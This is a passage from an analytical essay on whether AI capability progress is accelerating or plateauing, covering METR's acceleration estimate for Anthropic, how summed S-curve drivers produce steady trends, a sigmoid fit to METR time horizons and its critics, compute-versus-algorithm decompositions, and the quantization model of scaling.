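Later models raised the frontier further. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gives an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gives about 1.7. He argues that results from unreleased models rule out a jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change in the rate, though someone who looked only at released models could still make a case for it.

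Those results come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and had access to internal benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this is higher than the figure in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

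Adding unreleased models to a chart can make progress seem faster than it is. Suppose a developer normally finishes a model three months before releasing it. If the chart uses release dates for older models and completion dates for the newest ones, it shows a normal year's progress in nine months, and the pace seems to rise by a third. Using the same kind of date for every model would avoid the problem.

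The estimate also depends on the method more than the interval suggests. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices in the analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's index underestimated the company's earlier models, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is an error, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

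Any such ratio also depends on the baseline. METR's baseline begins around the time of the acceleration that Ho and colleagues found, so it already includes the faster progress of 2024. But Infobae reports that METR cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look more exceptional than it is. METR also notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

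METR attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI, which goes further than Anthropic's account did in April. The public cannot verify this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster too. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

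## How a steady trend can arise from a series of S-curves

Combining benchmarks removes the S-curves of individual tests but not those of the drivers. Even so, a series of drivers that all flatten can add up to an almost perfectly straight line.

### Adding up the steps

Suppose that each driver adds a logistic step of height A to the index, and that a new driver reaches its halfway point every Δ years. A third number, w, sets how long each step takes. The index at time t is then

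C(t) = … + Aσ((t + Δ)/w) + Aσ(t/w) + Aσ((t − Δ)/w) + …

A driver goes from 10% to 90% of its full gain in about 4.4w years. Over any period of Δ years, each driver reaches the stage that the previous driver was at when the period began. The index therefore rises by exactly A, the full gain from one driver, so its average rate over the period is A/Δ for any value of w.

The rate at a given moment is

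rate = (A/Δ) × [1 + (2q/sinh q) cos(2πt/Δ) + …], where q = 2π²w/Δ

and sinh q = (e^q − e^(−q))/2. The remaining terms only matter when the steps are very abrupt. Because sinh q grows exponentially, a little more overlap between drivers removes most of the variation. The rate varies by about 14% on either side of its average when w/Δ is 0.25, and by about 0.2% when w/Δ is 0.5.

In the table, each driver adds 28 ECI points and a new one arrives every two years, so the average gain is 14 points a year.

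| w/Δ | Time a driver takes from 10% to 90% of its gain | Slowest and fastest rate, in points a year | Largest distance from a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 years | 1.9 and 35 | 5.1 points |
| 0.25 | 2.2 years | 12 and 16 | 0.6 points |
| 0.5 | 4.4 years | 13.97 and 14.03 | 0.01 points |

The score of a recent frontier model such as Claude Fable 5 has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so an analyst would see the steps in the first row but not in the second. In the second row, each driver produces most of its gain over roughly the time until the next one takes over. A smooth trend is therefore weak evidence that a single steady process produced it.

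### What a constant rate requires

A constant rate is harder to get than a smooth line because new drivers of similar size must keep arriving at regular intervals. If one driver in the second row never arrives, the rate drops to about 2 points a year when that driver would have been halfway, and the index stays 28 points lower from then on.

The trend is also less steady when drivers differ in size. If drivers arrive on time but their sizes vary independently, with a standard deviation of 50%, the rate typically varies by about 41% when w/Δ is 0.25 and 29% when it is 0.5. Many small drivers would average out better. The variation falls to 14% with a driver a quarter of the size every six months, each still taking 4.4 years. If each driver were instead 20% larger than the last, the rate would double after about four drivers, and the trend would curve upward.

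Equal drivers on a regular schedule do not reproduce the actual record very well. In the second row of the table, the fastest rate is only 1.33 times the slowest. In 2024, the actual rate rose to 1.95 times its earlier value, and the faster rate lasted well over a year. Either reasoning was a larger driver than those before it, or several drivers arrived close together. Epoch AI notes that developers made several related changes within a few months. They used more reinforcement learning, had models write out reasoning before answering, and spent more computing power on each answer. An analyst could count these as one driver or three, so the number of drivers in a trend depends partly on how a driver is defined.

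Growth from any finite list of drivers also has a ceiling. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, criticises single logistic curves for setting the ceiling too low. It replaces a curve that levels off at 10 with three successive waves, but their heights of 4, 3.5 and 2.5 also add up to 10. Splitting the curve changes the path, but the ceiling only rises if someone adds a fourth wave.

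### A sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that AI progress might be about to level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They fitted the curve

time horizon = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂),

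where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The fitted curve has its inflection point, where the horizon gains the most minutes per month, on 6 June 2025. METR had tried a sigmoid on earlier data and found an inflection point far in the future.

Ge and colleagues also propose a reason for a plateau. In their account, larger models and more data produced exponential growth until the cost of scaling became prohibitive, and reasoning then took over. They write the horizon of a reasoning model as

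γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where base and reasoning are each a function of the release date. For models without reasoning, the bracket equals 1. When both functions are sigmoids, base capability has its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. A version of the paper for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, has the title *Position*, followed by the flat statement that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. It also calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

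Under Ho and colleagues' conversion, each gain of about 4.5 ECI points doubles the time horizon, so drivers whose effects add on the index multiply one another's effects on the time horizon. A model in which drivers multiply is therefore consistent with the sum of steps above.

### Why the errors cannot settle the question

Ge and colleagues compare the curves by their mean squared error in minutes. The last column shows what each fit was trying to minimise.

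| Curve | Mean squared error | What the fit minimised |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | Squared error in minutes |
| Base × reasoning, sigmoids | 204 | Error in predicting success on tasks |
| METR's exponential | 340 | Squared error in the logarithm of the horizon |
| Base × reasoning, splines (flexible curves) | 512 | Error in predicting success on tasks |
| Base × reasoning, exponentials | 2,875 | Error in predicting success on tasks |

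The single sigmoid has by far the smallest error, but it is the only curve that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising that error. The base-times-reasoning model with sigmoids includes the single sigmoid as a special case, in which reasoning contributes nothing. If they had fitted both by minimising the same error, the base-times-reasoning model could not have done worse, yet its error is more than seven times as large. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how they fitted each curve.

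Measuring errors in minutes also gives most of the weight to the latest models. If a curve predicts 140 minutes for a model with a horizon of 160, the squared error is 400. If it predicts 8 minutes for a model with a horizon of 4, the squared error is 16, although the prediction is twice the true value. The four years of exponential growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, therefore hardly affect the fit.

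Ge and colleagues calculated all the errors in-sample, on the same 15 models they used to fit the curves. They acknowledge this and say that the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair. They present the sigmoid as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and don't claim to have made a rigorous forecast.

### What the theorem shows

Ge and colleagues support their account with a theorem about a product of k sigmoids,

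f(x) = σ(x − s) × σ(x − 2s) × … × σ(x − ks),

where x is time and s, the gap between inflection points, is at least 2. Before the drivers reach their inflection points, f grows like e^(kx). After the last inflection point it stays between 1/4 and 1. In between, it follows roughly

f(x) ≈ exp(−(s/2)(k − x/s)²),

which still rises, but by a smaller and smaller percentage.

The logarithm of f makes the pattern easier to see. A sigmoid grows exponentially well before its inflection point and is nearly flat well after it. The growth rate of f is therefore roughly the number of drivers that have not yet passed their inflection points. With four drivers, it falls from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0. The doubling time is 4/3 of its original length after the first inflection point, twice its original length after the second and four times its original length after the third.

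This function's percentage growth rate can never rise, but METR's doubling time fell from seven months to four in 2024. Under the theorem, every driver also grows exponentially from the beginning. For AI, this would mean that reasoning was already multiplying models' abilities in 2019, years before developers trained models for it.

The equation that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data avoids this problem because of the "1 +" in the bracket. The reasoning factor stays near 1 until reasoning takes off, then rises and levels off at 1 + γ₂. On a logarithmic scale, this rise is an S-shaped step like those in the sum of drivers. If factors like this keep arriving at regular intervals, the horizon keeps growing exponentially. The theorem leaves out the "1 +" and assumes a fixed number of drivers, so it proves that growth ends when the drivers run out but cannot show that they are running out.

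### Alexander's reply and the next models

The blogger Scott Alexander responded in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He agrees that every exponential trend eventually flattens, but argues that people tend to expect the flattening far too soon. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters did the same for the growth of solar power. Alexander puts Ge and colleagues at the top of his list of such mistakes because the next AI model did not follow their curve.

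METR later measured a time horizon far above the ceiling of the fitted logistic curve. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection point, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling cannot be much above four and a half hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives that model a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes.

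That estimate is uncertain, but only a very large error would make it consistent with the curve. METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, and halving the 12-hour estimate would still leave six hours. Using only tasks that METR has kept private reduces the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Noise in the estimated task lengths could matter more, as METR cannot rule out that correcting for it would cut the horizon by 60%, to just under five hours. The comparison with Ge and colleagues' ceiling is also approximate, because METR had switched to a larger set of tasks after producing the data they used.

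Their dataset was already slightly out of date. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date. The model's horizon of 293 minutes is slightly above the highest plausible ceiling. METR points out that small differences in early data can lead to very different ceilings, as with forecasts from a new benchmark's first few scores.

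Time horizons may even understate how well progress has held up since 2024 compared with earlier progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. They found that difficulty rises very little between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes was within this easier range, which frontier models had passed by 2025. A doubling of the horizon has since represented more capability than it did at GPT-4's level.

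METR's chart may not be able to show whether growth continues. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that even the larger task set has relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the horizons on the chart stop rising, the most likely reason may be that METR has run out of hard enough tasks.

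Other data can partly test a later prediction of the base-times-reasoning model. A logistic curve's percentage growth has halved by its inflection point. The model places that point in 2024 for base capability and in June 2026 for reasoning. An index that roughly follows the logarithm of the horizon should therefore have slowed noticeably by autumn 2026. Instead, the newest ECI scores were above the earlier trend.

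### What the data cannot rule out

Ge and colleagues also make a more modest claim, that data alone cannot rule out a plateau, and later models have not refuted it. In the example where drivers of 28 points arrive every two years and w is six months, suppose that no driver follows the current one. When this last driver reaches its halfway point, the index is still rising by 15 points a year, slightly faster than its long-run average, so a forecaster who looked only at the trend would have no warning of the slowdown. The rate falls to 6 points a year after one year and to 1 point a year after two.

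Drivers that take longer to run out give earlier warning. With w at one year, the rate has dropped to 10.5 points a year when the last driver is halfway through its S-curve, and two years later it is still 3.5 points a year. But an analyst needs at least several months of data to distinguish the slowdown from noise, and must also know w to predict what happens next.

Alexander's own example shows how a succession of technologies can end. Airspeed records rose through three or four generations of engines, as each improved until it reached its limits and the next replaced it. By his account, the last generation topped out at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had a strong enough economic reason to develop another. An engineer who knew the engines' limits and an economist who knew what a replacement would cost could have predicted this, but a chart of earlier records would not have shown it.

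For people who lack that kind of knowledge, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it already has. If the current era of AI progress began in 2019, the median forecast is that it will last another seven years, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

This figure depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander says that we should count from the last time the trend changed shape. Ho and colleagues found such a change in April 2024, about two years before he wrote. That starting date gives about a 50% chance of another change within two years, which could be a slowdown or a further acceleration. Lindy's law is a reasonable objection to someone who is certain that a plateau is imminent, but it is too sensitive to the starting date to support a precise forecast.

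### Computing power and better algorithms

Alexander asks anyone who predicts a plateau to look at the inputs to AI progress, such as the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic improvement. Ho and colleagues offer a simple account of both, using the equation

C = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is its effect on capability, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. If compute multiplies by the same factor every year, it can produce a straight line without any succession of drivers, for as long as developers can afford it.

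Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each family, the models shared a training recipe and differed mainly in scale. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for the frontier models and found that it rose by 0.297 units a year.

If developers multiply training compute by five every year, compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units a year. Algorithms add about 0.30, for a total of 0.57 units a year, close to the observed trend of 0.55. In ECI points, the total is about 13.5 a year and the observed trend is about 13.

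This agreement is much less impressive than it looks. Ho and colleagues obtain b by subtracting k ln F from a model's capability, so adding compute's contribution back must return roughly the original trend. The table shows the same calculation with the k from each family.

| Model family | k | Yearly gain from fivefold compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
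| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

The sum hardly changes, even though compute accounts for 55% of it with one family and 33% with another, so a wrong value of k would go unnoticed. The calculation is not entirely circular, because the fivefold growth in compute is a separate assumption and Ho and colleagues leave out distilled models, which learn partly from other models' output. But it tests little more than whether that growth roughly matches the compute of the models in the data.

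The split between compute and algorithms is very uncertain. Each family has only four models, and all of them come from one developer. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the low k from LLaMA 3.1 but found no good reason to exclude it. Across the three families, their estimates of how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability range from no reduction to a factor of 50. They also assume that k is the same for small and large models, which they did not have enough data to test.

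The split between compute and algorithms matters if compute grows more slowly. Suppose developers only double their compute each year, while algorithms keep improving at the same pace. The average k then gives about 0.41 units a year, or 10 ECI points instead of 13.5. If compute stopped growing, the ECI would still rise by about 7 points a year, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 12. Algorithms might also improve more slowly in that case, because researchers need compute for their experiments.

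In this account, b combines most of the successive S-curves without showing them separately. Ho and colleagues call reasoning models a notable algorithmic improvement, but their method counts the effect as part of a steady rise in b. A straight line fitted to b would not show whether another such improvement is coming.

Some drivers of progress, such as reinforcement learning, can briefly grow faster than total compute. If reinforcement learning's share of training compute rises from 1% to 50%, it gets 50 times as much even if the total stays the same. After that, it can barely grow faster than the total. A commenter in the discussion of *METR Time Horizons* interprets METR's 80% horizons this way, suggesting that scaling up reinforcement learning produced a rapid rise up to o3, after which the trend returned to its earlier slope at a higher level. Epoch AI's analysis supports the jump but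 not a return to the earlier slope, since it also found a steeper slope for reasoning models.

### Many small skills behind a smooth curve

Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that capability rises smoothly with compute, but individual abilities often appear suddenly as models grow. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer an influential explanation of how both can be true in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They propose that a language model learns many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that it has either learned each one or not. Larger models learn more quanta, starting with the most useful.

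Suppose that predicting a random piece of text requires the nth most common skill with probability proportional to 1/n^(a+1). A model that has learned the n most common skills does badly only on text that requires one of the others, and the probability of that is roughly proportional to 1/n^a. So although the model learns each skill in a single jump, its average loss (its error in predicting text) falls towards its minimum along a smooth power law as it learns more skills. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), loss follows the same law as models get larger.

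Michaud and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. In each subtask, a small neural network had to work out whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks failed at each subtask below a certain scale and learned it above that scale, while the average loss over all subtasks fell along a power law.

The evidence from real language models was less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured how well the Pythia models, a family of seven with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, predicted about 10 million tokens of text. The average loss of the first six followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, which means halving the loss would take about 4,200 times as many parameters. The seventh model did not fit the curve. A few tokens became predictable abruptly at one model size, but the loss on most tokens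 improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on several skills at once. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small jumps can add up to almost any gradual curve.

Later work has kept the idea of separate skills but questioned much of the rest of the theory. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that researchers have to search for the quanta after training, and often find ones that do not match any skill a person would recognise. It also criticises the theory for treating skills as independent. Models do seem to learn some skills in a fixed order. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that they master the parts of a task before the whole. It also cites Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), who measured a language model's loss separately for different groups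 of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

The original theory also has trouble explaining the effect of training length. It assumes that the time a model takes to learn a skill is proportional to the skill's rarity, so loss should fall more slowly with additional training steps than with additional parameters. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares it with a "Domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another at a steady pace. The Domino model predicts the same exponent for steps and parameters, which seems closer to published results, although the paper does not claim that it fully describes how models scale.

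Averaging over thousands of small skills can explain why one training method improves smoothly with scale. It is much less useful for explaining steady progress across a series of methods, because there are few technologies such as reasoning and each has a large effect, so their irregularities do not average out. The frequencies of skills in the training data also determine the order in which a model learns them and how much each one helps, but nothing comparable determines when researchers will invent the next method or how much it will add.

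Even within a single method, models can run out of skills to learn. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to cases where developers have too little text and train on it repeatedly. Repetition does not add new examples of rare skills, so both the size of the model and the amount of distinct text limit how many skills the model can learn. Once text is the tighter limit, a larger model gains little, and further progress requires new data or another driver.
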